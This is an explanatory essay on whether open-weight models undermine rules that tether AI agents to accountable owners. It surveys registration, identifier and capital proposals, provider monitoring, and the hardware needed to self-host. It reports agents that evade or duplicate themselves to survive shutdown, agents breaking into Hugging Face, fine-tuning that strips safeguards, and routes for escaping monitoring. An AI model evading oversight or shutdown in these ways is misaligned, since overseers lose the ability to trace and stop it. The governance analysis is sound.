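# Whether the spread of open-weight AI models makes it pointless to tether closed-model agents

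## Tethering, open weights and the objection

In AI governance, tethering means keeping AI agents dependent on people and companies that can be held legally accountable and can cut the agents off. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives browsing the internet, making purchases and booking travel as examples. In 2025 and 2026, lawyers, economists and AI researchers proposed several tethering rules. Most rely on registration and identity checks, and some also rely on financial guarantees.

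The obvious objection to tethering is that anyone can download a capable AI model, run it on a computer nobody inspects and ignore the rules, so the rules bind only people willing to obey them. This objection is harder to judge than it looks, because an agent needs more than a model to act and "pointless" can mean at least three things.

### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a model, in practice a large language model, which is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a developer sets by training on huge amounts of text. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the weights to the connections between nerve cells, because together they determine what the system can do. The weights do nothing by themselves, so an ordinary and often quite short program sends the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far,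 both as text. The model returns text that names a next step. The program carries out the step, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task ends. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (Cowen and Pearson, August 2026) describes an agent as a "while loop", after the programming instruction that repeats a block of code.

The agent needs tools to carry out the steps, such as a web browser, a command line, an email account, and perhaps a bank card or a cryptocurrency wallet. It also needs computing power. The loop will run on an old laptop, but a strong model needs specialised chips. Most users rent these chips without noticing, because they reach the model over the internet.

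An agent's script, model and memories can be combined in different ways. Cowen and Pearson point out that one script can call several models, and several scripts can call the same model, each with different memories. They mention OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that anyone can run on their own machine with any model they like. This matters for tethering because someone who runs OpenClaw at home with a company's model depends on that company at every turn of the agent's loop, while someone who uses a model stored on the same machine does not.

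To store the model at home, the user needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters, and everyone else sends requests to a service. Self-hosting means running a model on hardware one owns or controls. Hardware is unverified when no accountable party checks who owns it, where it is and what it runs. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards and repurpose the model for harmful work without the developer's oversight, and that nobody can recall the weights once they are public.

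### Tracing an agent and stopping it

An agent is tethered when it depends on an accountable person or company that can identify it, refuse it service or switch it off. Tethers serve two purposes, tracing and stopping. Tracing means finding the person or institution that has to answer for something the agent did. Stopping means ending the agent's activity, or at least withholding something it needs to continue.

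Many arrangements either identify who is responsible for an agent or let a company shut it off, but not both. If a registered owner runs an agent in his basement, a court can find him, but no outside company can turn the agent off. If an anonymous customer opens an account with a stolen card, the model company can close it in seconds but doesn't know who the customer is. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were traceable to a firm worth suing, but that didn't keep them out of Hugging Face's servers. Know-your-customer checks, under which a company verifies a user's identity before granting access, aim to do both. Hendrycks and colleagues favour them for model companies partly because the company can then revoke the access of anyone who tries to get round the safeguards, and that person has to pass an identity check again to return.

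Cowen and Pearson call an agent "untethered" when nobody has a workable way to trace its actions back to a legally accountable person or institution. They list several ways this can happen. Some people set agents loose on purpose. A creator may die or disappear, or may live in a country like North Korea, beyond the reach of ordinary law. A shell company may own the agent on paper and have no assets to pay a claim. Or an agent may spawn subagents that spawn further subagents, until no one can connect the last of them to a person.

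Few of these routes require an open-weight model. A shell company can rent a closed model, and a university that self-hosts an open model for its students is easy to find. The spread of open weights is therefore one of several ways for agents to lose their tethers, and a rule that fails for open-weight models may still have some effect on the other routes.

Cowen and Pearson compare an unreliable kill switch to an antibiotic that leaves part of an infection alive, because the agents that happen to detect or evade shutdown survive, copy themselves and pass on whatever saved them. They note that some platforms already let people create agents that have no activity logs or kill switch and can duplicate themselves when someone tries to stop them. They think a fine is less dangerous than a threat of shutdown, since an agent that faces only a fine still has a future inside the system to protect.

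### The main proposals

In a March 2025 strategy paper, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose giving each AI agent a unique identifier that ties it to a human-backed legal entity. A person who deals with an agent online may not know where it runs, who deployed it or how it has behaved before, and so has little hope of a legal remedy if it does harm. The three also want it to be customary for agents to refuse to serve or trade with any agent that lacks such a link. A company with only AI agents behind it would not count as a human-backed entity. Nobody would have to police every agent, because the tethered ones would refuse to deal with the others.

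The strategy already treats dangerous open-weight models as a problem for which identifiers are not the main remedy. Its table of threats and responses lists nonproliferation, meaning securing chips, weights and access to models, as the response to "unleashed AI agents" (powerful systems that someone lets loose without safeguards). The strategy also calls for an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

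Hendrycks returned to identifiers in August 2026 in a paper with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Leo Wu of the Center for AI Safety. They describe a design from a workshop of twenty-five people, in which an agent registers with a third-party registry, tethers itself to a principal (the person or firm it acts for) and receives a pseudonymous identifier (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). They liken the identifier to a licence plate, which reveals little by itself but lets an injured party trace the owner through the registry. Checking is optional and can be more or less thorough. A shop might ignore identity altogether, confirm only that an identifier exists, or ask what the agent has authority to do. This keeps friction low and needs no new legislation, but it means an agent with no identifier loses only those customers and suppliers who choose to check.

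*How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes to close that gap by requiring any agent that takes economically significant actions to hold a valid registration, and requiring businesses to verify it. A business that failed to check might share liability for what the agent did, and unregistered agents might lose access to the legitimate financial system. The registry would record a special corporation with a cryptographic key and a human owner, so no one would have to decide where one agent ends and the next begins. The paper acknowledges that training models to identify themselves will not be enough, because other providers and downstream users may get round the training.

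In a July 2026 paper, Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University considers the case where no owner can be found. In the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, she distinguishes three situations: one firm builds and deploys the agent, the developer and deployer are separate but known, or neither can be identified. She tests each against five doctrines of liability, from agency law to strict liability, and finds that all five fail in the third situation because there is no one to bear responsibility. In her view, making the agent a legal person would not solve this, because a lawsuit could name the agent but there would be no representative, no assets and no way to stop the activity. She instead proposes six layers of rules, drawn from the regimes for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers: registration, identification,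 verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. Suspension is the layer that stops an agent, while most of the others support tracing or ensure that money is available once tracing succeeds.

Her comparison with ships has attracted the most attention. Cowen and Pearson quote her as saying that at sea "statelessness itself triggers enforcement", so a vessel with no flag is suspect for that reason alone. An agent without a registration would likewise be "presumptively unlawful", and every compliant provider might refuse it without having to find out who is behind it. The comparison is weaker when it comes to compensating victims. If a ship's owner is bankrupt or unknown, authorities can arrest the ship and sell it to compensate them, but they cannot do that to a program on a machine they are unable to locate.

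Cowen and Pearson build on her idea and ask whether untethered agents should have to hold capital. They call this an "exploratory test" and say it is not a recommendation. They borrow from bank regulation, where a bank that stands to lose its own money first takes fewer risks. An agent would have to post capital to register under a lasting cryptographic identity, and then show its credentials to rent computing power, open a bank account or trade. The law would act on agents indirectly, by making computing providers and trading partners liable if they dealt with an unregistered one. If a registered agent did damage, a court could seize its capital to compensate the victims. Cowen and Pearson hope this would also make agents more careful, because an agent with less money can buy less computing power and an agent with none cannot run.

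For this to work, the agent has to persist from the act to the penalty, it has to value money, and courts have to be able to reach its assets. Cowen and Pearson acknowledge that each condition is shaky. They also see a limit to how much capital a rule can require. They suggest that an 80 per cent requirement on American banks would push much lending to less regulated firms, and a heavy requirement on agents could have the same effect. The requirement is also circular for an agent with no backer. The agent must earn its capital before it can register, so it must already be able to survive and make money outside the system that registration was meant to make indispensable.

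Two related proposals take other approaches. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach borrows from corporate law and proposes limited liability as an incentive for people who deploy agents to register voluntarily. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes tethering each agent to an identified legal person and checking its acts, before it performs them, against legal instruments that person has signed.

Nearly all of these schemes work through the intermediaries an agent needs in order to act: model providers, cloud companies, payment firms and identity services. In a reply to Cowen and Pearson, James Broughel explains that this is because a legislator cannot require anything of an agent that has no one behind it, but can require a great deal of the firms it buys from.

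### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the case against tethering looks like this:

1. A tether works only through an owner or an intermediary who complies with the rule.
2. Anyone can download a capable open-weight model, alter it and keep it for good.
3. A person who runs that model on unverified hardware, with a freely available agent program, needs no model provider and no cloud company, so neither of them can identify the agent, refuse it service or switch it off.
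4. The people whose agents are dangerous will take this route.
5. Restraining agents that are not dangerous does nothing for safety.

Conclusion: tethering is pointless.

Tethers depend on compliance almost by definition. The claim about downloading is also true, but "capable" is a relative term. Open-weight models reach a given level of capability some months after the best closed models do. Because of this lag, the strongest abilities at any given moment are available only through a service. If the lag is short, or if models of last year's standard can already do the harm in question, the premise stands more or less as written.

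The claim about self-hosting is right about the two intermediaries it covers, but there are others. An agent that pays for something, signs a contract or logs in to a service still has to deal with banks, shops and websites, whatever machine its model runs on. These intermediaries may help a lot against an agent that has to move money, though they may not help much against one built only to write malicious code.

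The assumption that all dangerous agents will be self-hosted is doubtful, because agents can do damage without anyone planning it. They may do it by accident, because an owner was careless, or because a shortcut was the fastest way to finish a legitimate job. Cowen and Pearson compare such an agent to an ordinary driver who mostly obeys the law but sometimes speeds, and who slows down under the threat of a ticket. They observe that thousands of people have already set up OpenClaw bots in the usual way, with what passes for reasonable care. Most of those people presumably don't want to evade anything. If their agents cause a fair share of the harm, then restraining law-abiding users does improve safety, and the last premise fails too.

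### A concession and a reply

Cowen and Pearson concede much of the objection. They say registration will miss providers who do not comply, privately owned hardware and stolen credentials. They add in a footnote that checks on computing power might work as long as a few large firms own most of it, but that even then the checks would catch only agents that rent it, not those that run open-source models on their own hardware. The agents the rules do catch were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

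They still support registration despite this. People also find ways to transact anonymously, and the aim is to make operating outside the system difficult. An agent outside it can accumulate cryptocurrency, but it will have trouble buying property with it or enforcing a contract. It seems nearly settled to them that agents can survive outside the system to some degree, but how much those agents can do is still an open question.

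Broughel concedes the point but denies that it is damaging. He argues that any rule burdens those who comply, while people who operate covertly always escape it. Know-your-customer rules are supposed to ensure that every bank account has a documented owner, yet people fake identities and hide behind shell companies, and nobody concludes that banks should stop asking who their customers are. He says a regime should be judged on "whether it improves behavior at the margin".

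Broughel also defends working through intermediaries, which has had a bad reputation in the United States since Operation Choke Point, a programme begun in 2013 in which the Justice Department pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. He faults the programme for its choice of targets and its lack of an open legal basis, but he thinks the technique itself is legitimate. It may be the only one available for an agent with no owner to fine.

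His remarks on email spam are perhaps more useful here than the banking comparison. He notes that nobody could tax spam because email runs on an open protocol and much of the spam comes from hijacked machines. A handful of companies brought it under control once they handled most inboxes and learned to filter it, even though the senders remained untethered. Open-weight agents might be brought under control in the same way, though spam is a much milder threat than some of what people fear from agents.

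The reply shows that patchy coverage is not the same as failure, but not that identity rules achieve much. Cowen and Pearson cite a 2011 United Nations report which found that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of laundered criminal proceeds. Seizures are a poor measure of deterrence because they leave out crimes that people never attempted, but the figure is hardly encouraging. The test of improvement at the margin also suits some harms better than others. The harm from fraud and spam is cumulative, so a rule that improves the conduct of ninety-nine agents in a hundred removes a good deal of both. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a single person who unleashes one capable system without safeguards could be enough for a loss of control, and the same rule might leave the chance of that almost unchanged. Broughel himself accepts that if fully untethered agents become common, they will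 be mostly beyond the reach of policies like this one.

### Three meanings of "pointless"

Someone who calls tethering pointless may mean that it has no effect on any dangerous agent. One good counterexample would refute this, such as a dangerous agent that still needs an intermediary willing to refuse it, or a misbehaving agent from a closed lab that someone traced and shut down thanks to its tether. The relevant evidence is therefore which services a self-hosted agent can do without, and what happened when agents from closed labs misbehaved.

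Or the critic may mean that tethering does not reduce total risk, even if it stops some dangerous agents. The rule may push users from tethered systems to untethered ones (displacement), where nobody monitors the risks they create. Hadfield and colleagues worry that strict payment limits could do this in finance by driving agents to cryptocurrencies. The gain may also be short-lived. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from the few developers who first have it to anyone who wants it, may give untethered users the same ability before the rule has done any good. Measurements of the diffusion lag bear on this claim, as do models of how overall risk changes when a rule covers only the most capable systems. The answer also depends on what people do during the adaptation window, the period when a dangerous capability exists at the frontier but is not yet freely available. Hendrycks and colleagues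 defend nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

The most modest claim, and the hardest to refute, is that tethering reduces risk too little to justify its drawbacks. Identity systems can expose private information, and Hadfield and colleagues warn that people may have to keep proving they are not machines. An agent cannot use the capital it has to post. A government that controls the intermediaries may pressure them for purposes the law never authorised, as happened with Operation Choke Point. The relevant evidence is how much checking a tethering rule requires of ordinary users, how many of them it drives to open models, and whether it can focus on the acts that matter most.

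Even if all five premises were true, they would apply only to today's dangerous agents, whose owners are already divided into those who comply and those who self-host. They don't cover how a rule would change that division. A strict rule might push careless but harmless users to open models. A mild rule, or one that offered a benefit such as Werbach's limited liability, might bring some of them back.

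## Which tethers a downloaded model escapes

Downloading a model frees its user from the company that would otherwise have served it. But the agent still has to run on somebody's chips, and if the model is very large, the user may only end up relying on a cloud company instead.

### Sorting agents by how they run

Four questions place an agent:

1. Where does the model run? If the agent's program sends its requests to a company, that company handles every request and can refuse the next one.
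2. Who owns the chips? An operator who loads downloaded weights onto rented chips still has a landlord, who holds a billing account and can switch the machine off.
3. Does the job involve money or proof of identity?
4. Which websites and tools does the job require, and do they check who is calling?

How well each party can tether an agent depends on whether it can trace the agent to someone accountable, whether it can stop the agent, and how easily the agent could do without that party. A host that turns a customer away achieves little if a competitor soon accepts him.

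The table gives the answers for four common arrangements. It assumes each party has noticed something wrong and is willing to act, so it shows the most a tether can do.

| How the agent runs | Model provider | Computing provider | Payment and identity services | Websites and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model inside its lab | Can trace and stop | Can trace and stop (often the lab itself) | Can trace and stop, but an internal agent may never need them | Can stop access to themselves; can trace only through a login or identifier |
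| Closed model called from a user's machine | Can trace to an account and stop | Neither: the program runs on the user's own machine | Can trace and stop; usually neither for cryptocurrency in the owner's own wallet | Can stop access to themselves; can trace only through a login or identifier |
| Open weights on a rented cloud | Neither | Can trace to an account and stop | Can trace and stop; usually neither for cryptocurrency in the owner's own wallet | Can stop access to themselves; can trace only through a login or identifier |
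| Open weights on unverified hardware | Neither | Neither | Can trace and stop; usually neither for cryptocurrency in the owner's own wallet | Can stop access to themselves; can trace only through a login or identifier |

Payment firms and websites have much the same powers in every row, because they deal with what the agent does and don't care where its model sits. How an agent runs determines whether a model company or a cloud company has a hold on it. What the agent is for determines the rest. (A home user's internet provider could in principle name the subscriber behind a network address, but software that relays traffic through another country gets round that easily.)

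A lab has the most control over its own agents but the least outside help. It is both the model provider and the operator, and may also own the chips, so if it misses something, there may be no other company to notice.

People can run an open-weight model on rented cloud computers in two ways. Some hosts offer the model as a service, receiving the prompts and sending the replies, which puts them in the same position as a closed-model company. Other customers rent processors and load the weights themselves. The cloud company then knows which account is paying, for how many processors and for how long, but it doesn't usually see what the agent is doing. It can shut the agent down just as quickly, but it will struggle to work out afterwards which customer's agent did what.

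### A closed model and a program at home

Suppose someone installs an agent program such as OpenClaw on a laptop, gives it a browser and an email account, stores its memories on the laptop's disk and connects it to a closed model. Nearly everything about this agent is in the owner's home, but each step still requires a request to the model company, sent with a key that identifies the account. A job of two hundred steps means at least two hundred requests, and the company can refuse any of them. If it closes the account at step ninety, the agent stops, even though the program, the tools and the memories of those ninety steps are still on the laptop.

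In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) counted this arrangement among those a company can watch. They use "deployer" for a firm that runs a model and serves it to users, whether it offers a finished agent or only the underlying model. Their example is AutoGPT, an early agent program that strings together calls to OpenAI's GPT-4. The deployer can see the model's inputs and outputs, so it can attach an identifier to the agent's requests, watch for misconduct as it happens, and keep logs. Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial fraction of agent activity, since the most capable models were available only through them and using a service may be more convenient than running a model.

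A company can screen requests as they arrive without storing them, and Chan and colleagues note that some cloud firms already offered certain customers such terms. Such a company can stop an agent while it is acting but has little evidence to give a court a month later. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the terms that large providers published as of May 2026. OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and customers could opt for an arrangement with no retention. Google's cloud platform kept them for 90 days on its standard tier. For certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's, Google logged prompts and responses for 60 days whatever the developer's own retention rule, so two companies may monitor a customer who reaches a closed model through a cloud platform.

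This tether's power to stop is stronger than its power to trace. Ansari describes Anthropic's published procedure as escalating from slowing a customer down to suspending and then terminating access. Even before any such slowdown, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed only 50 requests a minute. The power to trace depends on how reliably an account identifies the person behind it. Ansari calls what providers do "authenticated account identity" and distinguishes it from the full know-your-customer checks that regulators impose.

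Two things can weaken even a company's power to stop an agent. A user may build one agent out of models from several companies, so that no company sees enough of the job to object. And because a program like OpenClaw works with any model, an owner who loses their account can connect the program to a downloaded model. The agent keeps its memories and tools but loses whatever the closed model could do that the open one can't, which may be a lot or very little.

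### When the user bypasses the provider

Chan and colleagues also described how downloaded models make this kind of oversight harder. In what they called decentralised deployment, individuals or firms run downloadable agents on a cloud or on their own hardware, and a malicious person might do so specifically to avoid regulators' notice. They argued that companies supplying computing power and those supplying tools and services could still exercise some oversight.

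Computing providers can notice large deployments because these use a lot of resources. Large deployments are also more worrying, since one person can do far more with a vast number of agents. Businesses rent computing by default, and big providers can often run software more cheaply than customers can on their own machines. If a provider could tell that a large customer was running agents, it might ask for proof that the customer had adopted identifiers or logging. This is a reasonable check on a firm that runs ten thousand agents, but it does little about one agent on a handful of processors. Hendrycks and colleagues fear a person who unleashes a single capable system, and that person might need only a handful of processors.

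Tool and service providers can set conditions on access. A bank, for example, might refuse any agent without an identifier from a deployer it trusts. But as Chan and colleagues point out, an agent can ignore the channel meant for software and use the website as a person would. If the site then asks for proof that the user is human, the agent may forge or steal an identity document. Chan and colleagues reply that developers may still prefer the software channel because it is more convenient. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2024. According to Ansari, Anthropic and OpenAI both sell "computer use" tools, which let a model operate an ordinary screen as a person would.

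Both checks also have drawbacks. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, and Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If useful services admitted only agents from certified deployers, people would feel pressure to use those agents even when they were a poor fit, for instance because they worked badly in a language with few speakers. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the certification requirement to services where misuse could do grave harm, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. They also suggest that a court or regulator could consider compliance when deciding how far a user who runs his own agent is liable.

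### Fifteen mechanisms, and whom they work against

Ansari's survey, published in September 2026, is the most detailed inventory so far of what a provider can do when someone uses a model. Of the twenty mechanisms it covers, six monitor use, seven verify that a report about use is true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rated the readiness of each on a four-point scale, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less depth, Amazon.

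| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider has the commercial technology in production | 15 | Account identity and request tracing, access control, rate limits, off-switches |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs integrating or scaling up, over two to three years | 2 | Proof that the model ran inside a sealed part of a chip |
| Requires R&D | Research exists but key components are missing, for perhaps five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced a given output |
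| Speculative | An academic idea without a working product | 1 | Energy accounting for each request |

The four examples in the top row are roughly the tethers available to a model company. Request tracing identifies the customer, and the other three slow or cut off the customer's access. All four providers offer at least part of each, so a law requiring these tools would mostly require companies to continue what they already do for billing and abuse prevention.

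However, "currently deployable" means only that a product exists. Ansari stresses that this doesn't establish how well the product would serve a regulator or resist someone determined to defeat it. The ratings also involve judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed on five. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, that gives 0.74 on a measure that penalises small differences lightly and 0.53 on one that treats all differences alike.

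Ansari assessed the twenty mechanisms at three levels of resources for each of four roles: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends it requests, and the fine-tuner who modifies it. Thirteen mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against one with the resources of a state. Deployers are much harder to constrain. Nine mechanisms are adequate against a deployer with few resources and two against one with moderate resources. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, seventeen fail completely and the other three (sealed hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and rate limits) offer only partial protection.

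A hobbyist who is a customer of a closed-model company faces the thirteen mechanisms that are effective against weak users. Once he runs an open-weight model on his own machine, he becomes the deployer, and most of the mechanisms rely on the deployer to report honestly and apply the rules. Ansari's readiness ratings therefore hold only if the deployer cooperates, and the objection to tethering is based on the premise that he won't.

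The figure of nine for weak deployers probably also overstates how well tethers hold on models run at home. Ansari rated services from commercial providers and treated models on consumer machines as a gap in coverage, without scoring them separately. Ansari also observes that enforcement collapses once a deployer can self-host, and an individual can do that with a small enough model. The partial mark for rate limits is hard to accept in this setting too. Ansari's reason is that even a state has to use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but a person who runs a private agent on his own server has no reason to use one.

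Ansari reaches much the same conclusion about the bottom row of the table. When a model runs on a customer's own machine, with no network supervisor or commercial service behind it, there is no common point at which anyone can monitor it, and identity checks and access licences lose their force. Ansari's fallback is to control the chips themselves. Networks such as Petals and Bittensor, which divide one request among many people's computers, fall between the cloud and a customer's own machine. They have a network identity that someone could monitor, but an operator whose work is spread over several countries may have no single hosting provider.

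### What fine-tuning removes

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples. A hospital might use it to adapt a general model to its records, and someone else can use it to remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. With enough examples, this works on any model, so training a model to resist it can only make the job tedious.

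Whether a fine-tuner can escape a control depends on where the control sits. Ansari separates habits trained into the weights, rules in the program around the model, and controls on the platform that serves it. Fine-tuning can remove the trained habits. Rules in the program, such as a ban on certain tools, survive unless the fine-tuner also controls that program. Platform controls, such as separate classifiers that screen outputs, account limits and customer suspensions, survive unless the fine-tuner controls the platform.

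When Casper and colleagues call outside safeguards trivial for a user to disable, they are describing someone who has the model in his possession. Ansari is describing someone who has altered a model that another company still serves, so the two claims don't conflict. Fine-tuning makes an agent more likely to do harm, but removing its tether requires control of the machine it runs on. If a hosting company runs a model whose refusals have been fine-tuned away, the company can still screen its outputs and close the account. If the fine-tuner runs the same model on his own server, he can delete the screening program.

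For this reason, Ansari's scores for fine-tuners look too low as a guide to tethering. Ansari rates the off-switch as inadequate against a highly capable fine-tuner, but suspending an account works equally well however the model behaves. Ansari deliberately scored each mechanism as a whole, without crediting the platform controls that survive, and acknowledges that crediting them would raise some scores. Anyone asking whether a hosted open-weight agent has a tether should count those controls.

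A developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights, whatever the host does. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o, both from OpenAI. The company restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it published the weights.

### What a large model needs

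The case in the bottom row of the table requires hardware that the operator controls, and how much depends on the model. The weights have to fit in memory, and their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is among the strongest open-weight models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's technical blog, cited by SemiAnalysis, and NVIDIA's documentation for a version adapted to its chips (NVIDIA, 2026). Developers usually compress such models to about 4 bits per parameter. At exactly 4 bits, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes (TB). NVIDIA's H200, a common data-centre processor, has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the weights alone would need ten of them.

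The real figure is somewhat higher. The files the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded came to 1,561 GB, which takes twelve such processors. They are larger partly because some parts of the model stay at 16 bits and because compressed formats store extra scaling numbers alongside the parameters. *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal computer that could run trillion-parameter models, gives sizes for two other open models that work out at 4.5 bits per parameter. The table below applies both figures to several models, including two from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a recent open-source family whose smallest model has 0.9 billion parameters and is meant for phones.

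| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 4.5 bits | 141 GB processors needed at 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 18 GB | 1 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 375 billion | 188 GB | 211 GB | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 563 GB | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 900 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 1,575 GB | 12 |

A model of 30 billion parameters needs about 15 GB of memory when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. High-end consumer graphics cards have 24 or 32 GB, so the model fits on one card with some memory left for the text it is processing. People can buy such a card without anyone approving the purchase or knowing what they run on it.

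Kimi K3, by contrast, takes many processors to run. A model needs working memory on top of its weights, so practical set-ups are larger than the size of the weights suggests. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 processors or eight comparable ones from AMD as the easiest way to run it. A separate recipe, vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), lists H200s as verified hardware and uses two machines, which agrees with a user's deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*. Hyperstack got the model running on 32 older H100 processors. The cloud company Northflank (2026) reports that the recommended configuration for a service with many customers was 64 or more processors.

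These requirements are for running the model at a comfortable speed, and someone willing to wait can manage with less. K3 activates only 16 of its 896 "experts" (specialised blocks of parameters) for each token, or fragment of a word, it produces, so most of the weights are idle at any moment and could be kept in slower, cheaper memory. The *deploy guidance* for Kimi K2.6, a smaller model in the same family, describes a set-up in which ordinary processors share the work with eight mid-range graphics cards, producing about 25 tokens per second under a load of 48 simultaneous requests. That is slow for a busy office but may be fast enough for an agent left to work overnight. If a machine like the one in *HyPAIC* reaches the market, running a trillion-parameter model at home will no longer take a rack of equipment.

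### Who hosts open-weight models

Hyperstack's 32 processors rented for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a 30-day month. A company or a well-organised criminal group could afford that. But renting puts the agent back on the cloud, where the provider holds its billing account and can shut it down. To avoid depending on a provider, the operator has to buy the machines and house, power and cool them.

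Most users have little reason to do either. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* gives Moonshot's price as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, $64 buys nearly 4.3 million output tokens, so someone who rents the 32 processors would have to generate almost 1,200 tokens every second, day and night, before their own copy became cheaper. The true break-even point may be well below that, because agents read a great deal and this calculation leaves out what the user would have paid Moonshot for input. The Standard also cites a Reuters report that most users are unlikely to run a model of this size themselves.

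Download counts also suggest, though only roughly, that models of moderate size spread much further than the largest ones. NVIDIA's version of Kimi K3 showed 1,893 downloads in a month on Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights would take up about 60 GB at 4 bits, at over 3 million a month. The gap is large, but the counts aren't directly comparable, since many people will have downloaded K3 straight from Moonshot and automated systems may download the same files repeatedly. The counts also don't show whether a model went to a hosting company or to someone's home computer.

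Moonshot AI retains limited control over companies that host its Kimi K3 model. The licence requires a business that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot could in principle use that agreement to demand identity checks, although the published licence doesn't mention any. Hosts with lower revenue are exempt, as is anyone who uses the model internally without offering it or its outputs to third parties. The agreement therefore doesn't bind private operators, even those who would have complied with it.

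The objection's claim that a self-hosted agent needs "no model provider and no cloud company" is therefore true for two groups. The first is the firms, universities, governments and occasional rich individuals who own data-centre servers. No outside company can switch off their agents, but most of these owners are easy to find, and a court can reach them. The second is anyone with a good graphics card. These people are much harder to find, but they are limited to models of around 30 billion parameters unless they are willing to wait longer for a larger one to answer.

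## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most measurements from 2026 put the strongest open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The full range is about two to ten months, and much of that variation arises because researchers use different tests and define the lag differently. These figures are for the largest open models, such as Kimi K3, which needs a rack of data-centre processors. Models small enough to fit on one graphics card are further behind.

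### Months and points

A chart of test scores over time, with a line for the best closed model to date, can show two gaps between open and closed models. The vertical gap is the difference in points between the best open model and the best closed model on the same day. The horizontal gap is the lag in months, measured from when the best closed model had the score that the best open model has now.

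Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. It beat GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but trailed Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025 (153.5), so it lagged by at least five months on this index. It was also 6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7). Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), which widened the gap to nearly 8 points.

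The horizontal gap also grows by a day for each day after an open model's release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. A model's lag is therefore smallest on release day. Some researchers report that minimum, while others report an average over many days, which is higher for the same models.

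All these figures measure the age of the closed models that open ones have now matched. A policymaker would rather know when open models will match today's closed models, and the past lag is only a reasonable guess at that.

### Epoch's four months and eight points

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 index points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Its later analysis, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, found a gap of four months and 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The increase may not mean much, because the first average covers nearly three years, from January 2023, and the second only five months, so one or two well-timed closed releases could account for the difference.

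The newer estimate's two figures, a four-month lag and an 8-point gap, don't seem consistent. The best score on the index has lately risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, a four-month lag would equal a gap of 5 points, and an 8-point gap would equal a lag of 6.4 months (8 ÷ 15 × 12).

The way Epoch AI treats ties explains this. For each day, its analysts take the best open-weight model available and find the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They resample their benchmark data many times, recalculate every score each time, and count the open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. So an open model that is probably behind can still count as level. This happens often because the scores are imprecise. The plausible range for Kimi K2.6, for example, is 148 to 159, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is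 151 to 161.

The vertical gap has no such allowance, because it subtracts one best estimate from another. When Epoch's analysts required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. At 15 points a year, six months is 7.5 points, close to the vertical gap of 8.

Four months is closer to the shortest lag the data allow than to a best guess, so six months is a better starting point for converting Epoch's lag into a difference in capability.

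### Public and private tests

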